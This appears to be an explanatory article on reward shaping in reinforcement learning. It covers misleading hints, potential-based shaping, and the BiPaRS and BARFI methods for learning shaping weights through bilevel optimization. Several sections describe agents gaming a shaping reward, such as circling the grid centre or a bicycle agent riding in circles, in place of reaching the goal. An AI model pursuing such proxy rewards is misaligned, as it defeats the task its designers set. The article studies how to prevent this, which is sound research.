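# Learning state-dependent weights for human-supplied shaping rewards

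## Shaping rewards and how a designer's hints can mislead

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many tasks give rewards so rarely that the agent has almost nothing to learn from, so designers add extra rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping. It often speeds learning, but it sometimes trains the agent to do something other than the task. Since 2020, several research groups have published methods that use these hints without assuming that they are helpful. As the agent trains with the hints, a second process learns in which situations to apply them and how strongly.

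### A task on a grid

In an example task, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid and moves one square at a time. The goal is the top right corner. The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose its next action, here the square it stands on. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The agent receives a reward of 100 only for reaching the goal, which ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). This *true reward* defines the task, and the designer uses it to judge the finished policy.

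The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the reward of 100 for reaching the goal, eight moves from the start, adds 100 × 0.99⁷, or about 93, to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero for almost every state and action. An untrained agent moves at random and has no reason to prefer one move to another until it happens to reach the far corner. On 25 squares this doesn't take long, but a robot arm that has to reach, grasp and place an object before it earns any reward may wait a very long time. In the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) credits Laud and DeJong with the idea that a good hint shortens the "reward horizon", the number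 of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When that horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task.

So the designer adds a hint: 50 for entering the centre square, which lies on a shortest path to the goal. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, used these same payments to test a method for learning weights. The hint is a *shaping reward*, and the simplest way to use it is to add it to the true reward:

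training reward = r + F

where r is the true reward and F the shaping reward. The agent trains on the sum, while the designer still judges it on r alone.

### When circling beats the goal

Leave discounting aside for a moment. Two trips back to the centre pay as much as the goal, and a third pays more. Discounting changes the sums but rarely the verdict. Suppose the agent has just entered the centre and collected its first 50. The corner is four moves away, so walking straight there yields 100γ³, which is 97 at γ = 0.99. The agent can instead step off the centre and back on for ever, collecting 50 on every second move:

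50γ + 50γ³ + 50γ⁵ + … = 50γ / (1 − γ²) ≈ 2,487

Circling is worth more than 25 times as much as finishing the task. An agent with a lower discount factor would circle too, because circling on this grid is worth more whenever 2γ²(1 − γ²) is less than 1, and that expression is never more than one half. A low discount factor can make finishing worth more only on a three-by-three grid, where the corner is two moves from the centre, and there it has to be below about 0.71.

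On the five-by-five grid with γ = 0.99, any bonus above 1.95 makes circling the better policy. That threshold is about a fiftieth of the reward at the goal, and few designers would guess a value that low. Gupta and colleagues report that the failure also occurs in practice, where a standard learner trained on the plain sum settled into looping around the centre.

Bahrpeyma recounts the best-known case, from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination and rewarded it for progress on the way. The agent rode in circles, collecting the progress reward again and again, and did not reach the goal.

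Errors of this kind are hard to avoid because a designer's knowledge is seldom numerical. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent for the shooting game Doom. The agent's designers have to put a value on picking up an object, firing, losing health and losing ammunition. They don't know which values are appropriate, and they will probably try many versions before the agent plays well.

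Gupta and colleagues call a hint misspecified when a policy that is optimal for the sum of the hint and the true reward may not be optimal for the true reward alone. *Misleading shaping* is the practical form of this fault, in which simply adding the shaping reward leads the learner to a policy that does worse on the true reward. The centre bonus is misleading at 50 but not at 1, although the idea behind it is the same.

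### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that cannot cause circling. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Added up along a trajectory with the usual discounting, the contributions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
= −Φ(s₀) + (γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

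The total shaping reward is therefore the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so shaping does not change how policies rank. The optimal policies also stay the same, a property called *policy invariance*.

The centre hint can take this form if the centre has potential 50 and every other square has potential zero. Entering the centre then gives a shaping reward of 49.5, and leaving it gives −50. An agent that starts on the centre collects a discounted shaping total of −50 whether it circles for ever or leaves once and walks to the goal. Walking to the goal is therefore better, because it also earns the 100 at the corner.

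In tasks that end, the discounted sum of shaping rewards after T moves includes a leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T). The designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero or otherwise ensure that this term does not depend on the agent's actions. If the goal had a potential of −200, for example, an agent would do better by never reaching it.

Conversely, as Bahrpeyma states the theorem, a shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies under all environment dynamics must have the potential-based form, apart from rescaling the reward as a whole. A plain bonus of 50 is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

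### Why invariance does not make a hint useful

Invariance guarantees that the hint does not change which policies are best, but not that the agent will find one of them sooner, which was the reason for adding the hint.

Tabular Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like one without shaping whose table starts at Φ instead of zero, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing values within a state, as most such agents do. The designer's hint is therefore an initial guess at the values, and a good guess speeds up learning. If the designer gives the high potential to the bottom right corner instead of the centre, the agent starts with an inflated estimate for a useless square and has to unlearn it. It will still reach the goal, but later. The ideal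 potential would equal the true value of every square, but a designer who knew those values would not need the agent to learn them.

Potential-based shaping works worse for policy-gradient methods, which much of the work on learned weights builds on. These methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when a high return follows it. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected adjustment unchanged and can make individual adjustments noisier. The expected adjustment stays the same because, by the cancellation above, the shaping rewards from any state onward add up to −Φ of that state whatever the agent does next, and such a constant cannot favour one action over another on average.

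In 2025 experiments that Bahrpeyma describes, Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same constant to every potential had a clear effect on neural-network learners, although in theory it should make no difference. Potential-based shaping may therefore help in ways the theory does not capture, but this result does not give designers a way to tell in advance whether a particular potential will help.

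### Learning how much of the hint to use

A different response is to keep the hint in its raw form and multiply it by a number that the system learns. Hu and colleagues write the training reward as

r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

where f is the designer's hint for taking action a in state s and z is the *shaping weight*. Training then has two parts. An *inner loop* trains the policy on this weighted sum. An *outer loop* adjusts the weights, and the only thing that counts there is the true return of the policy that the weights produce. Mathematicians call such a nested arrangement *bilevel optimization*, because the objective of the outer problem depends on the solution of the inner one. A weight near zero switches the hint off. Nothing in the formula keeps z positive, so the outer loop may also drive it below zero and invert the hint, turning a bonus into a penalty.

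On the grid, a weight of 1 on the centre bonus makes the agent circle and earn a true return of 0. Any weight below 0.039 brings the bonus under 1.95, and the best policy is then to walk to the goal, for a true return of 93. An outer loop that compared the two returns would select the smaller weight, even with no information about why the larger one failed.

A separate decision is whether to use one weight for the whole task, one per hint, or one per state. One weight for the whole task is enough when there is a single hint and only its size is wrong. But if the designer also penalizes the agent by the square of its distance from the goal, which is a good hint on an open grid, a single weight would have to shrink this hint along with the bad one. One weight per hint avoids this, but a hint may be right in some states and wrong in others. Gupta and colleagues built a hint that draws the agent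 towards the goal in the squares near the goal and holds it back in the squares near the start. A weight that applies everywhere would keep or remove both effects together, while one weight per state can keep the first and remove the second.

Dividing the weights more finely makes them harder to learn. With two hints, 25 squares and four moves per square, a single weight for the whole task leaves one number to learn, and a weight for each hint leaves two. A weight for each hint in each square makes 50, and a weight for each hint, square and move makes 200. All of these weights, including those for squares the agent rarely visits, must still be learned from the true return, which is one number per episode.

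A separate weight for each state also cannot express everything a designer might mean. An agent's first visit to the centre square is progress and its tenth is a waste of time, but both get the same weight unless the state includes some memory of earlier visits.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of judging a reward by what it leads an agent to achieve predates these methods by a decade. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" an observer uses to score the agent's lifetime. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

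Their first experiment put an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each time step without hunger added one to fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. Many produced fitter agents than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of these included a penalty for thirst. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty, with a narrow peak around 0.04 on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life but earned less fitness because they made drinking too attractive, the same failure as with the centre square. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues restated the framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* and extended it to agents that learn a model of their environment.

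An agent can do better on the designer's goal when it pursues a different one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced this benefit to the agent's limits. They varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan while it foraged for worms in a small maze, and searched for the best reward at each depth. At depth zero the agent acted at random and no reward could help. At eight steps or more it could always plan a route to the food, and the designer's own reward was already the best. In between, a reward for trying actions it had not taken recently brought large gains, in some cases as large as those from planning two more steps ahead. The best weight for a hint therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, and may differ between learning algorithms.

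Exhaustive search does not scale, and the gradient methods that replaced it at first worked only for agents that plan with a model. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the approach to agents that learn by policy gradient. Their system trains the policy on the true reward plus a learned one, and trains the learned reward on the true reward alone. It improved on the standard learner in most of the games and control tasks they tried. The system already has the two loops, but it learns its extra reward from scratch, with no human hint to evaluate, and the weight on that reward is a single constant that the experimenters chose after trying six values.

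A year later, in *Automatic Successive Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Auxiliary Rewards*, Fu, Zhan and colleagues (2019) gave each of several human-supplied hints its own weight and recalculated the weights at every training step. For a car that has to climb a hill, the hints were its height, speed and position. The method learned faster than fixed combinations of the same hints, although the published curves average only the best two of five runs.

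This method doesn't protect against a bad hint. All the hints are potential-based, so they share the same optimal policy by construction, and the method favours whichever combination is expected to produce the largest improvement on the shaped objective or the largest change in the policy. A raw bonus of 50 for entering the centre would score very well on either measure. The method assumes that every hint helps, which Hu and colleagues cite as a difference from their own. Theirs weights each hint separately for individual states and actions, instead of giving it one overall weight, and uses the true return to evaluate those weights.

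## The two-loop method and its gradient

Hu and colleagues call their method BiPaRS, short for "bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping". It comes in three versions, which differ only in how they estimate the *outer gradient*, the rate at which the true return changes as the shaping weights change.

### Two objectives and one policy

BiPaRS adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π, usually the connection strengths of a neural network, and the parameters φ of the weight function z. In a small task, φ can be a table with one weight per state, but Hu and colleagues used a second neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a weight. For cart-pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright, this network had a little over 200 parameters. Its output started close to 1 for every state, so the agent initially received the shaping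 reward almost unchanged.

The two loops solve this problem:

outer loop: choose φ to maximize J = E[ r(s, a) ]
inner loop: choose θ to maximize J̃ = E[ r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a) ]

Here E is the discounted average over the states and actions that the agent meets when it follows the policy.

Training alternates between the two loops. The agent first acts with its current policy, adds the weighted hints to the rewards it collects, and updates θ. It then acts with the updated policy and updates φ using the true rewards from this second batch, without the hints. The system also keeps two value estimates. Q(s, a) is the expected true return after taking action a in state s, and Q̃(s, a) is the expected return including the weighted hints.

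The outer loop has to account for how θ would respond to a change in φ. With θ fixed, changing φ doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so the derivative of the true return with respect to φ is zero. A reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues suspected that the method was just coordinate descent, a standard technique that improves one objective by adjusting one group of variables while the others stay fixed, but coordinate descent could not improve φ because of this zero derivative.

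### The outer-gradient theorem

The inner loop is ordinary policy-gradient training, which uses the policy gradient theorem:

∇_θ J̃ = E[ ∇_θ log π(s, a) · Q̃(s, a) ]

The symbol ∇_θ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to every parameter in θ. The factor ∇_θ log π(s, a) is the direction in which θ has to move to make action a more likely in state s, and Q̃(s, a) scales the move by how well the action pays. Hu and colleagues prove a matching theorem for the outer loop:

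∇_φ J = E[ ∇_φ log π(s, a) · Q(s, a) ]

The weights should therefore move in whatever direction makes actions with a high true value more likely.

The proof starts from the true value of a state, V(s), which is the sum over actions of π(s, a) · Q(s, a). By the product rule, its derivative with respect to φ has one part from the change in π and another from the change in Q. Q(s, a) is the immediate true reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and neither the true reward nor the chance of reaching each next state depends on φ. So the derivative of Q is the discounted derivative of V at the next state, which splits in the same way. Repeating this along the trajectory leaves a sum of ∇_φ π(s, a) · Q(s, a) over all the states the agent will visit. Writing ∇_φ π as π · ∇_φ log π turns this sum into the average in the theorem.

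The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the policy changes smoothly with φ. The second assumption is strong, because the best policy often stays the same over a range of weights and then jumps. The theorem also gives only a direction for the next step. Bahrpeyma's survey lists BiPaRS among the methods that use measured performance to choose their shaping but have no proof that it preserves the optimal policies.

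The formula cannot be evaluated directly because it contains the factor ∇_φ log π. The policy is an explicit function of θ, so standard software can easily differentiate it with respect to θ. The weight parameters φ do not appear in that function and affect the policy only through θ, over a long series of updates on randomly sampled experience. One could estimate the gradient by changing one parameter of φ at a time, retraining the policy and comparing the returns, but with 200 parameters this would take 200 extra training runs for each outer step.

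*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that does not need the derivative. It runs an evolutionary search over the parameters of a shaped reward and scores the resulting policies in validation environments. This kind of search has to train a policy, at least partly, for every candidate. Hu and colleagues instead approximate ∇_φ π in three ways.

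### A task with two actions

A task small enough to work out by hand shows how the approximations behave. It has one state and two actions, and each episode ends after one action. Action A gives a true reward of 1 and action B gives 0. The hint adds 2 for B and nothing for A, and its weight z starts at 1. The agent therefore initially trains on a reward of 1 for A and 2z = 2 for B.

The policy has one parameter, the *logit* θ, and chooses A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At the start, θ is 0 and p is 0.5. The true return is p, and the shaped return is p + 2z(1 − p). If the inner loop ran to convergence, the policy would settle on A for any weight z below 0.5 and on B for any z above 0.5.

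### Explicit mapping

The first version makes the weight an input of the policy. On the grid from the previous section, the agent would receive its current square together with the weight for that square. Since φ now enters the policy's own formula through z, the chain rule gives

∇_φ log π = ∇_z log π · ∇_φ z

and software can compute both factors. Attaching the weight does not change the task, because each state has exactly one weight at any moment and a state with its weight attached is only a relabelled state. The cost is proportional to m, the number of parameters in φ, which makes explicit mapping the cheapest of the three.

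The calculation holds θ fixed and measures how the policy's actions would change if its weight input were different. The relevant quantity is how they would change after training under a different weight. The two agree only if the network has learned to respond correctly to its weight input, and the inner loop does not require this.

The two-action task shows how this can go wrong. The simplest policy with a weight input has the logit θ + κz, where κ is another learned parameter. Suppose θ and κ start at zero and the policy takes one step of size 1. If z is 1, κ becomes −0.25 and the outer gradient is about −0.059, so the weight falls, as it should. If z is 0.4, κ becomes +0.02 and the outer gradient is about +0.005, so the weight rises, although a larger weight gives the agent more reward for the wrong action. At z = 0.4 the shaped rewards still favour A, by 1 to 0.8, so training increases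 both θ and κ to make A more likely. With κ positive, a larger weight input also makes A more likely, so the outer loop raises the weight.

A network trained on many states with different weights is more likely to learn the real dependence on those weights. Still, a reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues reasonably singled out explicit mapping as "somewhat ad-hoc".

### Differentiating one policy update

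The second version, *meta-gradient learning*, follows the effect of the weights through one update of the policy. Suppose the inner loop uses N samples and a step size α. The new parameters are

θ′ = θ + α · Σᵢ ∇_θ log π(sᵢ, aᵢ) · Q̃(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Hu and colleagues treat the old θ as a constant, so φ affects θ′ only through Q̃. They then replace Q̃ with the return that the agent actually collected after each sample, the discounted sum of r + z · f. The true rewards drop out when this sum is differentiated with respect to φ, which leaves

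∇_φ θ′ ≈ α · Σᵢ ∇_θ log π(sᵢ, aᵢ) · Σ_t γᵗ · f · ∇_φ z

where the second sum runs over the steps that followed sample i. The hint f multiplies every term, so a weight receives no signal from places where the hint is zero. Multiplying ∇_φ θ′ by the derivative of the true return with respect to θ′ gives the outer gradient.

In the two-action task this takes three lines, with a policy step size of 1:

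- The policy gradient is p(1 − p)(1 − 2z) = 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25, so the new logit θ′ is −0.25 and the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.438.
- The new logit is 0.25(1 − 2z), and its derivative with respect to the weight is −0.5.
- The true return changes with the new logit at the rate 0.438 × 0.562 = 0.246, so the outer gradient is 0.246 × (−0.5), or about −0.123.

The weight falls. Unlike explicit mapping, this calculation also gives the right sign at z = 0.4, because the derivative, −0.5, comes from the update itself.

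Computing ∇_φ θ′ directly produces a table with n × m entries for every sample, where n is the number of policy parameters. Hu and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. For each sample, they first multiply the derivative of the true return by ∇_θ log π, which gives a single number, and then multiply that number by the derivatives of the weights. This reduces the number of operations from about Nnm to N(n + m), or from roughly 30 million to 370,000 with their cart-pole networks and a batch of 1,024 samples.

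The single number is positive when a sample pushes the policy toward a higher true return and negative when it pushes the other way. The outer loop then raises the weights on hints that strengthened pushes toward a higher return. *AMFT* (2025) derives the same kind of formula for balancing imitation of examples against reinforcement learning when training a language model. There the outer gradient is the projection of the validation gradient onto the difference between the two training signals.

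Zheng and colleagues had already differentiated through a single policy update to train their learned reward. They pointed out that an exact calculation requires a second episode from the updated policy. To avoid collecting one, they reused the first episode and corrected each action for how much more or less likely the updated policy was to choose it. Hu and colleagues instead collect a second batch with the updated policy, which makes the correction unnecessary but uses more experience in every round.

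The meta-gradient formula describes a plain gradient step, but the learner in the experiments was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. It made 50 passes over its data per update and used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step using earlier gradients. Meta-gradient learning also requires a learner that follows a policy gradient. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) removes this requirement for learned rewards by computing the derivative with a simplified learner that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, in place of the real one. For policies that output a single action instead of probabilities, Hu and colleagues combine two of their ideas and make the weight an input of the value estimate Q̃.

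*MetaOPD* (2026) applies the one-update calculation to language models. A student model learns from a teacher, and a small network weights each token, or word fragment, of the training text. In each round, the student makes a trial update and the weighting network learns from the result. The student then returns to its old parameters and makes the real update with the improved weights. In BiPaRS, the policy instead keeps the update it made under the old weights. *MetaOPD* also differentiates through the optimizer's rescaling and the clipping of large gradients, both of which the 2020 formula leaves out.

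### Why the weight passes zero

In the two-action task, the weight keeps falling after the hint stops doing harm, which a designer might not expect. It passes through zero, and the method then inverts the hint. This happens because the derivative of the new logit with respect to the weight is −0.5 at every weight and the true return always rises with the logit, so the outer gradient is negative everywhere. The gradient only shrinks as the weight falls. From a policy at p = 0.5, it is −0.125 at a weight of 0.5, −0.123 at 0, −0.109 at −1 and −0.063 at −3.

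Inverting a misleading hint can help more than ignoring it, as a single update shows. Starting from p = 0.5, a weight of 1 lowers the probability of A to 0.438. A weight of 0 leaves only the true reward and raises the probability to 0.562. A weight of −1 inverts the hint and raises the probability to 0.679. A hint that always points to the wrong action identifies the right one as reliably as a good hint would, and ignoring it discards that information.

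Getting there takes time. The table below continues the calculation, also using a step size of 1 for the weight, and compares the agent with one that never received a hint.

| Round | Weight | Probability of A, learned weight | Probability of A, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 10 | −0.12 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 15 | −0.54 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
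| 20 | −0.61 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The weight crosses zero in round 10, when the policy has only just recovered to its starting level. The agent overtakes the one trained without the hint in round 21. A larger step size for the weights would shorten this delay. However, these figures use exact gradients, and with sampled gradients a larger step would also amplify the noise.

Inversion comes more from the approximation than from the problem BiPaRS is meant to solve. In the formal problem, the inner loop runs to convergence, so every weight below 0.5 leads to the same policy and the same true return of 1, and −1 is no better than 0 or 0.4. The one-update gradient pushes the weight toward −1 because the policy improves faster there.

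Inverting the hint can also help when the policy can never become fully certain. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, study an inner loop with a bonus for randomness, controlled by a temperature τ. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by τ. In the two-action task with τ = 1, a fully trained agent chooses A with probability 0.73 when the weight is 0 and 0.95 when it is −1, because the inverted hint offsets the forced randomness. Both cases fit the 2010 finding that a modified reward helps an agent by compensating for its limits.

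The two-action task is favourable to inversion because the opposite of its hint is perfect advice. On the grid, the opposite of the centre bonus is a penalty for crossing the centre, which only diverts the agent to other shortest paths, and a hint that is wrong at random has no useful opposite. But the two-action task also hides a benefit of inversion, because the true reward arrives after every action. The designer could therefore get the same effect as a weight of −1 by setting the weight to 0 and tripling the policy's step size. When true rewards are sparse, most updates contain no true reward for a larger step size to magnify, and an inverted hint can supply a signal between rewards. However, the outer gradient is zero until the agent has earned some true reward.

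A designer who wants only to switch hints off can forbid negative weights. The outer gradient then pushes a harmful hint's weight down to zero and holds it there. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) used such a bound in a related problem, where half of 5,000 training images of handwritten digits had been given wrong labels. The method learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each image from the error on a clean set, and it identified corrupted images. Allowing negative weights would have gained little, since knowing that a digit is not a 3 leaves nine possibilities.

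Hu and colleagues left the weights unbounded in cart-pole, and the weights turned negative under a harmful hint. In their simulated robot tasks, they restricted the weights to between −1 and 1, which still allows the outer loop to invert a hint but limits how much it can amplify one.

### Carrying the derivative across updates

Meta-gradient learning treats the old θ as a constant, although earlier weights helped to produce it. The third version, *incremental meta-gradient learning*, keeps a running record of that influence. Write h for the table of derivatives of θ with respect to φ, which starts at zero. After each policy update, Hu and colleagues compute

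h′ = (I + α · Σᵢ Q̃(sᵢ, aᵢ) · Hᵢ) · h + α · Σᵢ ∇_θ log π(sᵢ, aᵢ) · ∇_φ Q̃(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, of log π for sample i. The last term is the effect of the weights on the latest update, exactly as in meta-gradient learning. The first term passes on their effect on all the earlier ones, adjusted because a different starting point would have changed the latest step as well. Franceschi and colleagues had derived the same kind of recursion for tuning the settings of any iterative learner.

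Suppose the two-action agent makes two updates with the weight at 1, and the outer loop then computes the derivative of the true return with respect to the weight. The exact derivative, which includes the weight's effect on both updates, is −0.230. Meta-gradient learning includes only the effect on the second update and gives −0.116, about half the exact value.

The incremental formula gives −0.188, which is closer to the exact value but still too small in magnitude. The formula treats the sampled actions as given, although a different weight in the first round would have changed the policy and therefore the actions sampled in the second. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) examines this missing sampling correction as a separate source of error. In the two-action task, the Hessian term lowers the multiplier on h by 0.385, and the missing correction would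 raise it by 0.354. Because the two nearly cancel, dropping the Hessian term would give −0.233, which is closer to the exact value than the full formula's −0.188.

Hu and colleagues suggest reducing computation by either dropping the Hessian or approximating it with products of first derivatives. They give the computational complexity of the incremental version as Nn³, compared with N(n + m) for meta-gradient learning. For Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with a large state, they dropped the Hessian term and also shrank the policy network to two layers of 32 units.

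The estimate of Nn³ now looks too high. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, point out that software can multiply a Hessian by a vector with little computation, without writing out the Hessian. The recursion needs one such product for each weight parameter, and according to the analysis of Franceschi and colleagues, each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary policy update. With the cart-pole networks, a round of incremental learning would then take as much computation as a few hundred policy updates, which is a lot but far less than the cubic estimate.

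The size of h remains a problem. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) gives the memory needed for h as the number of model parameters times the number of outer parameters. In cart-pole, h has about 30,000 entries. In Humanoid, it would have roughly 200 million with the networks that Hu and colleagues used for their other robots.

The alternative is to work backwards through the last few updates, as software does when it trains a neural network. The running time then hardly depends on the number of weights, but the computer has to store the intermediate results of each of those updates. Kemaev and colleagues reorganized this calculation and cut its memory use by up to 95 per cent and its running time by up to 25 per cent. They did not test shaping weights, but the saving applies to any outer gradient of this form.

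### How far back to look

Differentiating through more updates makes the outer gradient more accurate on average but also noisier, because each update adds randomness from its own batch of experience. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, measured the effect in the video game Snake, where an outer loop tuned the discount factor and three other training settings. With fixed settings, the agent reached an average final return of 67. Differentiating through one update raised this to 85, and through three updates to 114. With ten updates, the return fell back to 86, and the outer gradient was about 23 times as noisy as with one. Each average comes from three runs, so the ranking of nearby values is uncertain, but the increase in noise is too large to be due to chance.

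The same researchers studied a chain of ten states in which the agent takes no actions and only predicts future rewards. The outer loop learned a separate discount factor for each state to filter out states with random rewards, much as BiPaRS learns a separate weight for each state. Differentiating through more updates led to faster learning and better predictions when the researchers averaged 256 estimates for every outer step, which removed most of the noise, but few real tasks allow that much averaging. In Snake, a weighted mixture of the gradients for one, two and three updates kept the return at 115 with less than twice the noise of the gradient for one update.

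This casts doubt on the incremental version of BiPaRS, which in effect differentiates through the whole of training. In 2020, a reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues asked about noise in this version and complained that the paper offered neither theory nor clear evidence on when to prefer each of the three versions. The later work favours an intermediate approach, differentiating through a handful of updates.

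### One weight or many

The two-action task has so far had a single state, so one weight was enough. We now add a second state, in which A again gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, but the hint for A is 2. Each episode visits both states once, and the policy has a separate logit for each state.

In the second state, the shaped reward is 1 + 2z for A and 0 for B. The policy gradient at z = 1 is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.679. The derivative of the new logit with respect to the weight is +0.5, and the derivative of the true return with respect to that logit is 0.679 × 0.321 = 0.218. The outer gradient is therefore about 0.5 × 0.218 = +0.109.

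A weight shared by both states receives the sum of the two signals, −0.123 + 0.109, or about −0.014, so it barely moves. If the outer loop continues from policies at 0.5, the weight drifts down to zero and stays there, because the sum is positive below zero and negative above it. In each state the hint identifies the better action perfectly once its sign is known, but an observer would conclude from the zero weight that the hint was worthless.

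When each state has its own weight, the two weights move apart. With an outer step size of 1, they are 0.877 and 1.109 after the first round, and the gap widens in later rounds. Once they reach −1 and 1, a single update from p = 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.679 in both states, compared with 0.562 for a shared weight of zero.

The argument for state-dependent weights depends on the shaping reward helping in some states and hurting in others. A reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues noticed that their first experiments lacked such a reward, and suggested one that helps when the pole leans one way and hurts when it leans the other. They added this test and a baseline that uses a single weight for all states. The baseline learned faster than BiPaRS when the shaping reward helped in every state or hurt in every state.

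The single shared weight learned faster because separate weights divide the evidence. Suppose the agent reached one of the two states in only one episode out of ten. On average, each update would move the policy there a tenth as far, and the improvement would count for a tenth as much in the true return. The outer gradient for that state's weight would therefore be about a hundredth of its size if the agent reached the state in every episode. A neural network reduces this problem by giving similar states similar weights, so updates from common states also adjust the weights of similar rare ones. The resulting weight is wrong wherever the shaping reward changes from good to bad between neighbouring states.

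Separate weights also give the designer less control over the reward. Where the hint is not zero, choosing z freely for each state and action can make z · f any number. The same reviewer proposed a comparison in which the hint is 1 everywhere and the weights start at 0, so that BiPaRS would learn a reward from scratch, as Zheng and colleagues did. With a real hint, the designer's knowledge still affects the reward through the starting point, the places where the hint is zero and the weights have no effect, and any smoothness the weight network imposes.

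## Differentiating through a learner that has finished training

BiPaRS estimates how the shaping weights affect the policy's recent updates. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues proposed BARFI ("behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization"), which instead estimates how the weights affect the policy at the end of training. BARFI also gives the outer loop more to adjust.

### A reward with three learned parts

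BARFI trains the policy on

u(s, a) + w(s) · r(s, a) + z(s) · f(s, a)

where r is the true reward, f the hint and z the shaping weight, as before. The new parts are w, a learned weight on the true reward, and u, a free term that can reward or penalize any state or action. The symbol φ now stands for the parameters of all three.

In BiPaRS the weights have no effect where the hint is zero. On the grid with the centre bonus, the outer loop can therefore change the reward in only one square. The free term can put a reward on every square, for example one that rises toward the goal, and so give the learner frequent feedback that the designer did not provide.

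It can also compensate for flaws in the learning algorithm. In theory, a policy gradient should give less weight to states that the agent reaches later, but most implementations omit this discounting. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for any given policy, some learned reward makes the flawed update equal the correct one. The proof sets the inner loop's discount factor to zero and sets the reward for each action to its true value, rescaled by how often the agent visits the state with and without discounting. The outer loop still has to find this reward, which changes whenever the policy does. The reward also has to depend on the action, whereas the free term in the grid, cart-pole and Mountain Car experiments depended only on the state.

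The free term makes it harder to tell whether the agent used the hint. Suppose that at the centre z is 1 and u is −50. The hint and the free term cancel, so the agent trains on the same reward as if z and u were both zero. A map of z would make the hint look fully in use in the first case and switched off in the second. The weight on the true reward, w, causes a similar ambiguity, because the centre bonus stops being misleading when z falls below 0.039 or when z stays at 1 and w rises to 26.

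For a hint that was wrong only near the start, Gupta and colleagues plotted z and the sum r + z · f, which leaves out u and w. They compared BARFI with learners that receive the hint directly or as a potential, but not with BARFI run with the hint set to zero, which would show how much the hint contributed. The ambiguity is smaller in cart-pole because the hint there depends on the action, so a free term that depends only on the state cannot cancel it. For a simulated running robot, they fixed w at 1 and learned a single number each for u and z, so those weights did not depend on the state.

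### How a trained policy responds to its reward

Let Δ(θ, φ) be the policy gradient on the learned reward, and θ* the policy parameters at which the inner loop converges. At that point no small change to the policy improves the inner objective, so Δ(θ*, φ) = 0. If the outer loop changes φ slightly and the inner loop converges again, Δ is zero again. The total derivative of Δ with respect to φ is therefore zero:

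∂Δ/∂φ + (∂Δ/∂θ) · (dθ*/dφ) = 0

Write A for ∂Δ/∂φ and H for ∂Δ/∂θ, the Hessian of the inner objective. Solving for the response of the policy, and then applying the chain rule to the true return J, gives

dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹A
dJ/dφ = −(∂J/∂θ) · H⁻¹A

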